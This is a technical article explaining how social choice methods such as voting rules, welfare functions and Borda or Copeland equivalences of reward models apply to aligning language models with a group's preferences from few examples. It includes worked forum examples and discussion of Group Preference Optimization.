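# Aligning a language model to a group's preferences from few examples, using social choice methods

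## The problem and the basic voting rules

Aligning a language model to a group means adjusting it so that its responses follow the preferences of a particular set of people, such as an online community, a country or a citizens' panel. Usually, the group can provide little preference data, often a few dozen judgments, and its members disagree about which responses are good. Methods for this setting therefore estimate what members want and use a rule to combine those preferences into one target for the model. The estimation relies on machine learning, largely on few-shot methods, which adapt a model to a new person or group from a small number of examples, usually without retraining it. The rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences can be combined into a collective decision.

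Gerard and Volkova (2026) observe in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* that a question about weight loss calls for a different response in a peer-support forum than in a medical advice forum or an academic discussion, although the facts are the same in all three. The moderators of a weight-loss support forum might want an assistant that follows the forum's own norms, and persuade some regulars to judge forty pairs of draft responses. Some of these regulars want blunt calorie arithmetic and others want encouragement. Most communities, like this one, have no annotation budget, and on sensitive topics asking members for judgments can itself do harm. Gerard and Volkova instead learn from the posts that a community accepts, without asking anyone. They add that acceptance is not consent, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part.

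Two tests on Reddit data suggest that even capable models are poor at guessing a community's norms. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models a description of a community, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the community had preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for blind guessing, and accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to tell comments in a community's top-scoring 5% from comments in its lower 70%, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three labelled examples from the community raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 0.58 to 0.60. A much smaller model, trained separately on up to 4,000 labelled comments from each community, scored 0.74, but few forums have that many labelled comments. Both tests treat upvotes as preferences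 and use models from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores may be out of date.

### RLHF, the reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

The usual way to teach a language model what people prefer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample responses from a model and show them in pairs to human annotators, who pick the better response in each pair. Each choice is called a comparison. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. How strongly they optimize for reward matters when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under strong optimization, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large share of probability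 from one response to the other.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Annotators see only a tiny fraction of what a language model might write, so the reward model has to generalise. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it must do this: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators in the sample to the wider population. In the standard setup, developers train one pooled reward model on everybody's comparisons. They can also replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which gives a majority-vote reward model, or fit a personal reward model that predicts one member's preferences.

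Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores produce choices. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. If there are only two responses, and 55 of 100 members prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The gap would be the same whether all 100 members were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly toward A, or 55 firmly supported A and 45 firmly opposed it. The formula treats the 45 as noise around a shared taste, which is reasonable when the question is whether a summary is accurate, but much less so for the weight-loss forum.

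### Three kinds of scarcity

Papers in this area speak of "limited data" when they mean quite different shortages, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Each member may have given only a few examples. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which is large for the field, with more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Yet the median participant contributed only 26 conversations. That is enough to learn something about a person's tastes, but hardly enough to train a reward model on that person alone. Asking the same people more questions would help, as would using data from members with similar tastes.

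A group may instead have only a few members in the data. PRISM, a multi-country preference dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, includes nine respondents from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. *PLURAL* (2026) excludes PRISM as a baseline partly because nine people are too few to train a country-specific version of a model. More answers from the nine Indian respondents would describe those nine better but would not show how closely they resemble the rest of India.

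Finally, a new group may arrive with only a few examples after other groups have supplied many. This is few-shot learning in the strict sense, and it works only to the extent that the new group resembles the earlier ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes one such method, PAL, which places people in a shared space of preferences and can then locate a new user from a few answers. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes the required resemblance precise by assuming that every party's reward is a different weighting of the same short list of features. Everyone's comparisons then help to learn the list, and each party needs only enough data to fit its own weights. If the new group cares about something on which the earlier groups never differed, the list will lack that feature and the few examples will be used to fit the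 wrong weights.

A fixed budget means choosing which of these shortages to accept. The moderators could collect their forty judgments by asking forty members once each or four members ten times each. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect, and on which comparisons, given a stated view of whose interests deserve priority.

### The call to treat alignment as social choice

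With more data, the moderators would learn who wants what, but they would still have to decide what the assistant should do about it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) called on alignment researchers to treat this as a social choice problem and to state explicitly who gives feedback, in what form, and by what rule developers combine it. The position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and contains no experiments. Its practical contribution is to show where in the RLHF pipeline developers could use a vote.

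The earliest place is before the reward model. Several members rank the same responses, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the developers train the reward model on the merged ranking. A vote can also come after the learning step. Here a model ψ first predicts how a member with features f would rate response y to prompt x. The developers then draw a representative sample of N members, real or simulated, and combine the predictions with a welfare function W:

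reward(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

The most radical version needs no further training of the language model. The model generates many candidate responses to each prompt, simulated group members vote on them, and the user receives the winner. Conitzer and colleagues leave the choice of voting rule open in all of these designs.

### Voting rules

A voting rule turns members' rankings into a collective choice. How much hangs on the rule can be seen in a set of 23 ballots that Conitzer and colleagues made up for three responses:

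| Members | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff each produce a different winner from the same 23 ballots. Plurality counts only first places, and B wins with nine. The Borda count gives a response one point for every rival that a member ranks below it, so with three responses a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to each member's next choice, and repeats until one response has a majority. C is removed first, with six first places. Four of its ballots go to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.

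Other rules start from head-to-head majority votes between responses. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in these votes. These ballots have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The cycle comes from combining the members' preferences, even though no single member has circular preferences.

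The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which leaves a three-way tie here. The Schulze rule also counts indirect wins, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines it by strongest paths. A path from one response to another is a chain of majority wins, and it is as strong as its weakest win. A response defeats a rival if its strongest path to the rival is stronger than the rival's strongest path back. Measured by winning margins, B's strongest path to A goes through C and has strength 3, while A's strongest path to B has strength 1. B's strongest path to C also has strength 3, and C's strongest path back has strength 1, so B wins.

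A maximal lottery picks a response at random instead of naming a single winner, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. For the 23 ballots, it picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, and this mixture breaks even against each of the three responses. A lottery suits a language model rather well, since the model already samples its responses at random.

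When a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland, Schulze and maximal lotteries always choose it, but plurality, Borda and instant runoff sometimes don't. Whether this counts against Borda has long been disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists modern defenders on both sides. It gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, in which C is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival head to head. C beats B by only 11 to 10, but B beats the weak candidate D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by 14 to 7. B wins the Borda count by 44 points to C's 38. Defenders of Condorcet object that B's result against D should not matter in a choice between B and C, while defenders of Borda see that result as evidence of how broadly people accept B. The dispute matters somewhat for language models because training a pooled reward model amounts, under idealised conditions,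 to running a Borda count.

The number of versions of an answer on the ballot also matters. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a dinner party in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split 26 to 26, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%. A rule has independence of clones if adding a near-copy of one option never changes whether some other option wins. Instant runoff, Schulze and maximal lotteries have this property for exact clones, but plurality, Borda and Copeland don't. The property is relevant to language models because a model asked for ten responses may well produce six paraphrases of the same one.

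Arrow's theorem (1951) covers methods that combine members' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If a method always produces a consistent ranking, ranks A above B when every member does, and orders A and B only by how members rank A against B, then one member must be a dictator, meaning that the group prefers one option to another whenever that member does. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule is deterministic and non-dictatorial and at least three options can win, a member can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

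It is less settled how directly these results apply to language models. An and Du cite Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model's possible responses form a vast continuum and the model itself changes as feedback comes in. They treat the theorems as warnings about what to check, which seems the right way to use them.

### Welfare functions

Rankings leave out how strongly anyone feels. A welfare function works from utilities instead, meaning numbers for how good a response is for each member, and turns them into one number for the group. Most of the welfare functions in this field belong to a single family, the power means. For n members with positive utilities u₁ to u_n and equal weights:

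W_p = ((u₁^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, or utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × u_n)^(1/n), which is called Nash welfare and ranks options in the same order as the product of utilities. As p approaches minus infinity, only the smallest utility counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) connects this case with John Rawls's theory of justice and its concern for the worst-off person. Lowering p gives more weight to members who are badly served. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) that only this family satisfies a short list of axioms, including symmetry between members and indifference to the unit of measurement.

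They illustrate the two ends with two options for two people, one giving them utilities of (3, 0) and the other (1, 1). The first option has the higher mean, and the second has the higher minimum. The second also has the higher product, 1 against 0, but the ranking by product depends on where zero is set. Adding 2 to every utility changes the products to 10 for the first option and 9 for the second, so the first now wins. This is awkward for RLHF because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, which don't determine a zero point. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to make all rewards positive, and acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

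Utilities are also easy to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6. The first evaluator can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

### One community, two winners

The weight-loss forum might have 100 members who rank three possible responses to the same question. Response A is blunt and full of numbers, B is encouraging with a few numbers, and C is encouraging with none. Fifty-five members rank them A, B, C. The other 45 rank them B, C, A.

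A wins by majority vote, since 55 members prefer it to both B and C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and plurality, instant runoff, Copeland, Schulze and the maximal lottery also choose it. The Borda count elects B, which earns 55 points from the larger camp and 90 from the smaller one, for a total of 145, against 110 for A and 45 for C. B also wins if each option is judged by its worst-off member, because nobody ranks B last, while 45 members rank A last and 55 rank C last.

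Either A or B could have the higher mean utility. If each member's first choice is worth 1 and last choice 0, A's mean utility is 0.55. B's is higher if the 55 members in the larger camp value B at more than about 0.18. Rankings cannot show whether they do, however many are collected.

B's Borda victory also has a weakness because it depends on the presence of C, which every member ranks immediately below B. This makes C a clone of B in the technical sense. Without C on the ballot, A wins the Borda count 55 to 45.

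In a more symmetrical example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, with B worth 1/2 to everyone. Pooling the comparisons gives a 50-50 split on every pair, so the pooled data don't identify B as the compromise. But maximizing either the Nash product or the minimum reward selects B when the two halves' rewards are kept separate.

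So far the forum has had 100 members, all of whose opinions were known. Suppose instead that it has many thousands of members, 55% with the first ranking and 45% with the second. Community disputes are often this close. If the moderators ask five members, drawn at random, to choose between A and B, a majority of the five will pick B about 41% of the time, even though most of the forum prefers A. The chance of this error is still about 31% with 25 members and about 16% with 101.

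A small sample affects some rules more than others. If the same five members give full rankings, their Borda count elects A about 26% of the time, while the full community's does not. The minimum goes wrong only when all five come from the larger camp, which happens in about 5% of draws. This favors the minimum in this forum because the camp it protects makes up 45% of the members. If the dissenters made up only 2% of the community, a poll of five would miss them about nine times in ten.

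## Pooled and majority-vote reward models as voting rules

Training one reward model on everybody's comparisons applies a voting rule, even though the developers do not choose one. Under idealised conditions, a pooled reward model applies the Borda count and a majority-vote reward model applies the Copeland rule. These two models are the baselines for most later methods, and they produce different winners on the forum's 55/45 ballots.

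### From comparisons to Borda scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the Borda result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They were studying "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. In a pooled dataset, the most obvious hidden context is who gave the label. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

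Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Let p(a, b) be the share of members who prefer a to b, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, with no limit on the amount of data. For one pair, write d for the reward gap r(a) − r(b), and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) for the Bradley-Terry probability that a wins. The training loss on that pair is

loss(a, b) = −p(a, b) log σ(d) − (1 − p(a, b)) log(1 − σ(d))

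The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p(a, b), the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(a) widens the gap in every pair that includes a, so the slope of the total loss with respect to r(a) is the sum of these differences over all of a's rivals. At the minimum the slope is zero for every response, which gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over all rivals c

The right-hand side is the average number of rivals that members rank below a, which is a's Borda count divided by the number of members. Training therefore adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted total wins match its actual total wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are inaccurate.

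To show that the rewards follow the Borda order, we can add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over every response c on the list. The function f is the same for all responses and always increases with t, so a has a higher reward than b exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

On the forum's ballots, B wins 1.45 contests per member (0.45 against A and 1 against C), A wins 1.10 and C wins 0.45. Only the differences between rewards matter, so we can set A's reward to 0. The fitted rewards are then about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

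| Contest | Members who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 63% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |

Each of the model's predictions is wrong, but the predictions for each response add up to the correct total. The model understates B's unanimous win over C and overstates B's result against A, which offsets the error. With this pattern of ballots, the pooled model ranks A first only when A's supporters make up more than two-thirds of the forum.

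Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward annotators who misreport their preferences. In this example, if 36 of A's 55 supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 145 to 109 and A wins with 110.

### The drafts decide

Besides plentiful data, the theorem requires that the model can give each response any reward, regardless of the rewards it gives the others. A best fit must also exist. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards. The most important condition concerns which pairs the annotators see.

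Halpern and colleagues give a version for unequal sampling, in which developers draw both responses in a pair independently from some distribution. A response's score is its chance of beating another response from that distribution. Against a draft of type A or B, A's chance of winning is 0.05 higher than B's. Against C, B's chance is 0.45 higher than A's. So B comes first if C makes up more than a tenth of the drafts, and A comes first if it makes up less.

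That share depends on the language model that writes the drafts. The forum's assistant learns to be blunt if the model rarely produces pure encouragement, and learns B's gentler style if it often does, even though no member has changed their mind. Adding paraphrases can also change the winner. With one draft of each type, C is a third of the list and B wins. Adding eight paraphrases of A or B reduces C's share to one in eleven, so A wins.

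With other sampling schemes, the ranking may not even match Borda's. The moderators might not collect judgments on B against C, for example, since everyone agrees about that pair. Because 45% of members prefer B to A and 45% prefer C to A, the remaining comparisons give A a score of 0 and B and C −0.20 each, which moves B from first place to a tie for last.

Chen, He and colleagues (*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, 2026) found a similar dependence in Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the Condorcet winner first for every community that has one. For each such community, some distribution does, but finding it requires knowing roughly what people prefer. For some sets of preferences, changing the sampling can move the best response to any rank except last.

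They also find that sampling cannot change the order if preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the majority's ranking. The forum does not meet this condition, because its majority ranking puts A first and C last, yet only 55% prefer A to C while everyone prefers B to C.

Halpern and colleagues describe a method from Procaccia and coauthors for handling near-duplicate responses. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer, and adding an eleventh changes little. But someone still has to define the distance between responses. In the forum, B would win if C's region covered more than a tenth of the space, so people would dispute the distance measure instead of the drafts.

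### Majority relabelling

The derivation for a majority-vote reward model differs only in the share p(a, c), which becomes 1 if a majority prefers a to c and 0 if a majority prefers c. The sum on the right then counts the contests that a wins, which is its Copeland score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes this relabelling for datasets with several labels per pair, and shows that it makes the reward model rank a Condorcet winner first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects already reduce their labels to the majority's choice and treat the other labels as noise.

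In the forum example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first. The relabelled data contain no disagreement, so the rewards would grow without limit if there were no penalty. With one light penalty, they are about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. Adding paraphrases of C doesn't change the winner, because A still beats each of them. However, adding clones can still change the Copeland winner when majorities form a cycle.

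Majority-vote labels discard the size of the majority. Splits of 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 produce the same labels and therefore the same rewards, so the language model trained on those rewards doesn't reflect the difference either. In standard RLHF, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means stronger optimization. Suppose the original model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1. With the pooled rewards, the trained model produces B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With the majority-vote rewards, it produces A 83% of the time, whether 45 members or five wanted something else.

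With only two responses to compare, both baselines favor the one the majority prefers and differ only in how strongly they favor it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention it less. Pooling does not help the minority here because the labels do not record how much the information matters to a student who needs it.

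However, pooled labels retain some trace of disagreement, which Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to use. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, with nothing in the data to show which criterion each label followed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels. They tested the models on 187 pairs, each with one safe response and one harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the pooled model.

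Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. Judging responses by the low end of that spread cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This suggests that a model can learn where people disagree without information about who they are. But using the low end favors caution, which suits harmful requests better than disputes about tone.

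### When everyone agrees and the model does not

So far, each response's reward could be set independently. Real reward models compute rewards from features that responses share, which introduces a different kind of failure. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each member's preferences also follow some weighted sum. The paper examines whether training satisfies two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every member prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets a higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking the model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

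Training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any other loss from a broad family of convex functions, fails both axioms, even with every member's complete ranking. The pooled forum model already broke the second axiom without any restriction on rewards, since majorities there support the order A, B, C. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because the Borda count always satisfies it.

Ge and colleagues' counterexample uses six responses, but three members and four responses are enough to construct one. Each response is scored for numbers and for warmth, relative to response c. Two members value both features equally. The third dislikes numbers and is indifferent to warmth.

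| Response | Numbers | Warmth | Utility to members 1 and 2 | Utility to member 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.53 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

All three members prefer d to c, yet the fitted reward ranks c above d. The labels record which response wins each comparison but not the margin, so this unanimous vote counts no more than the two-to-one votes in every other comparison. The best fit spaces out a, b and c in that order. Their scores for numbers nearly produce this spacing on their own, so numbers get a weight of about 0.35 and warmth only 0.18. Response d scores slightly lower than c on numbers and slightly higher on warmth, so these weights give it a lower reward.

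In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) liken the weights to a limited budget because disagreement keeps them from growing. The comparisons that are most common, or that involve the largest differences between responses, most influence how the fit uses that budget. A unanimous comparison between two nearly identical responses has little influence.

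Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. For linear rewards, they restored Pareto optimality by changing the data, in an idealised setting where comparisons point evenly in all directions of feature space and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Majority consistency can still fail in that setting.

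Majority relabelling has the opposite effect in the linear model. Ge and colleagues showed that it restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and that no linear rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could place there, while keeping every unanimously preferred response above its rival. A computer can do this quickly by solving a series of linear programs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing the two axioms, and relaxes the linear model to do so.

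It is unclear how much this matters for a community. The reversal in the table is very small. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy add that unanimity becomes unlikely as the number of raters grows. They apply the axiom to a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, treating each principle as a voter. In small samples, however, raters can all agree even when the community doesn't. If 90% of a community prefers one response, five randomly chosen members will all prefer it about 59% of the time, and a rule that enforces unanimity would then ignore the other 10% of the community.

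### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues asked why RLHF works well in practice although it fails almost every standard axiom. Their explanation is that, in most datasets, at most one annotator labels each pair. The observed share p(a, c) is then 0 or 1, so relabelling by majority vote changes nothing. The pooled and majority-vote models are therefore the same, and both rank the Condorcet winner of the labels first.

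This does not contradict Ge and colleagues. The majority consistency results differ because one setting uses all-or-nothing labels and the other keeps the 55/45 split. Ge and colleagues' majority-based loss satisfies majority consistency. The Pareto optimality results differ because one setting sets each response's reward independently and the other computes all rewards from shared weights.

The majority in Xiao and colleagues' theorem is also a majority of the labels collected for a pair, and those may come from a single person. Suppose the forum's moderators ask a different random member about each of the three pairs. The member who sees B and C will choose B. The other two labels each favor A with probability 0.55. A wins both its contests in 30% of cases and B wins both of its in 45%. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and the three rewards come out equal. The training respects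 the labels every time, yet B comes first more often than A does, even though B loses to A in the full forum.

Even with one label per pair, the data may not be all-or-nothing in effect. Suppose the moderators label a hundred slightly different pairs once each, and every pair has one blunt draft and one gentle draft. If the reward model cannot distinguish the blunt drafts from one another, or the gentle drafts from one another, this is equivalent to a single pair with a hundred labels, split roughly 55 to 45, and the model again averages the labels. Whether Xiao and colleagues' result applies therefore depends on how finely the model distinguishes responses.

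### Finer distinctions, more conflicts

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse this dependence. A reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues compare the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of people on each side of every pair, and show that the excess splits exactly in two:

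excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. A more detailed representation wouldn't remove the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce.

Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, in a cycle. Two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. To match each result, a model needs a reward gap of ln 2, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 3 ln 2. A detailed model does best by giving all three responses the same reward and predicting 50% for every pair, and the excess is then entirely agreement cost. If a coarser representation merges X and Z, together they beat Y exactly half the time on average, so the cycle is no longer visible. The model still predicts 50% everywhere, but the excess is now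 entirely embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that the most detailed representation can be a poor choice.

A model with a more detailed representation need not use the extra detail, so with unlimited data and complete freedom in scoring, its best possible loss cannot be worse than a coarser model's. In the X, Y, Z example, the two are equal. If the more detailed model has a higher total loss in practice, the cause is presumably limited data or the way the score is fitted. This is still a reason for a community with forty judgments to keep the representation small, but the moderators should know that a small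 representation fixes in advance which disagreements are treated as the same.

### The case for averaging

The usual defense of the Borda count, that it rewards broad acceptance, applies well to a shared assistant. Halpern and colleagues also describe the standard complaint that such a rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. How serious this is depends on the task. Blandness may matter little in a support forum's automatic replies but more in a writing assistant.

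The pooled model also ranks responses by their average utility when members' deviations from that average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. These assumptions suit annotators who share a goal and make random mistakes, but they fit the forum badly because its members disagree far more about A than about B.

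Without that assumption, averaging can choose a response whose mean utility is far below the highest. In another of their examples, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers a to each of the others. The Borda count still elects b, which averages 1.3 pairwise wins per person to 1.2 for a. Majority relabelling would have chosen a.

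The strongest practical argument for pooling is that it uses every label. If the forum's moderators use their forty judgments on eight pairs, with five members judging each, majority relabelling reduces them to eight labels. A 3-2 vote counts as much as a 5-0 vote, even though another five members could easily reverse the 3-2 result. The pooled model keeps the difference between the two votes and can combine many narrow votes on similar pairs into one fairly reliable estimate.

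Pooling also did better in the forum's five-member polls, where the Borda count missed the full community's result less often than a majority vote did. Part of that advantage comes from the example's 55% split, which is closer to the 50% at which the majority winner changes than to the two-thirds at which the Borda winner changes. In a forum split 65 to 35, the pooled model would be less stable than the majority-vote model.

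## Group Preference Optimization: predicting a new group's answers from a few examples

The pooled and majority-vote models learn from one set of members' comparisons. A group with few comparisons could also use comparisons from groups with many, and the best-known method for this is Group Preference Optimization (GPO). Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a small neural network on many groups' survey answers to predict the rest of a group's answers from a few of them. The network can then do the same for a group outside the training data, with no further training.

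GPO predicts what share of a group would choose each answer, for example 55% for one and 45% for another. These shares don't determine which response the group should get.

### How GPO works

Each example in GPO pairs an input x with a number y. The input x is an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of the meaning of a prompt and one possible response. GPO computes x by running the prompt and response together through a language model and averaging the model's internal representations of every token. The number y is the group's preference for that response. In survey data, the prompt is a question, each response is an answer option, and y is the share of the group that chose that option.

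The network that makes the predictions is a transformer, the same type of network that language models use, but a tiny one with six layers. The language model that supplies the embeddings doesn't change. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Pick a number m and split the group's examples at random into m context examples and the remaining target examples. All options for the same question go to the same side.
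3. Give the transformer the context examples with their y values, and the targets without them.
4. Adjust the transformer so that its predictions for the targets move closer to the group's real answers.

In symbols, training maximizes the average over groups and splits of

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, context examples), summing over all targets i

The group and the split change every time, so memorizing one group's tastes doesn't help the transformer much. It does better by learning which answers tend to go together, such as a group's views on gun laws and on taxes. Machine learning researchers call this meta-learning. For a new group, the few known answers become the context and the responses of interest become the targets.

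### Why order must not matter

A transformer normally receives the position of each input, because word order changes the meaning of a sentence. Poll results have no natural order, so if position affected the output, two moderators who entered the same results in different orders could get different predictions for the same forum.

GPO therefore leaves out the position information. Nothing then marks which y belongs to which x, so Zhao and colleagues join each x and its y into a single input. For a target, they replace the missing y with a zero.

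Predictions could still depend on order because of the mask, which determines which inputs each part of the sequence can draw on. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each item draw only on those before it. In GPO, the context examples draw on one another, and each target draws on the context but not on other targets. As a result, shuffling the context doesn't change any prediction, and shuffling the targets only reorders the predictions. The alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80 to 0.82 with this design and 0.77 to 0.78 with a standard transformer that encoded positions and used a causal mask.

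### The survey tests

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on two survey datasets that other researchers had released earlier in 2023. OpinionQA comes from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They used 500 of its contentious questions and 22 US demographic groups, such as Democrats, Hindus and people earning less than $30,000. GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with the World Values Survey. They used 14 of its 138 countries and 2,554 questions.

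They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. Each test group supplied 15 context examples when the embeddings came from the language model Alpaca 7B, and 20 when they came from Llama 2 13B. On OpinionQA, where most answers lie on a scale, the score for a question with N options is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the predicted distribution has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the real one. Most of GlobalOpinionQA's answer options have no order, so its score uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

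GPO scored highest on both datasets. With Alpaca, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.95 on OpinionQA, depending on how many groups it had trained on. Averaged over both language models and all three splits, its score was 7.1% higher than the next-best method's on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA. In-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself on the same few-shot task, came second on OpinionQA and took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. In a separate test on Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough to raise GPO's score.

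When Zhao and colleagues gave GPO an embedding of a description of the group, its score fell by 0.01 to 0.02. They suspect that GPO's small transformer, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge needed to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group.

Two features of these tests make them easier than the weight-loss forum's problem. First, each example is a poll result, so "fifteen examples" means fifteen answer shares calculated from survey responses, whereas the moderators have forty individual judgments. They could divide these into eight polls of five members each, but if the true split is 55 to 45, the typical error in a poll of five is about 22 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with shares this noisy.

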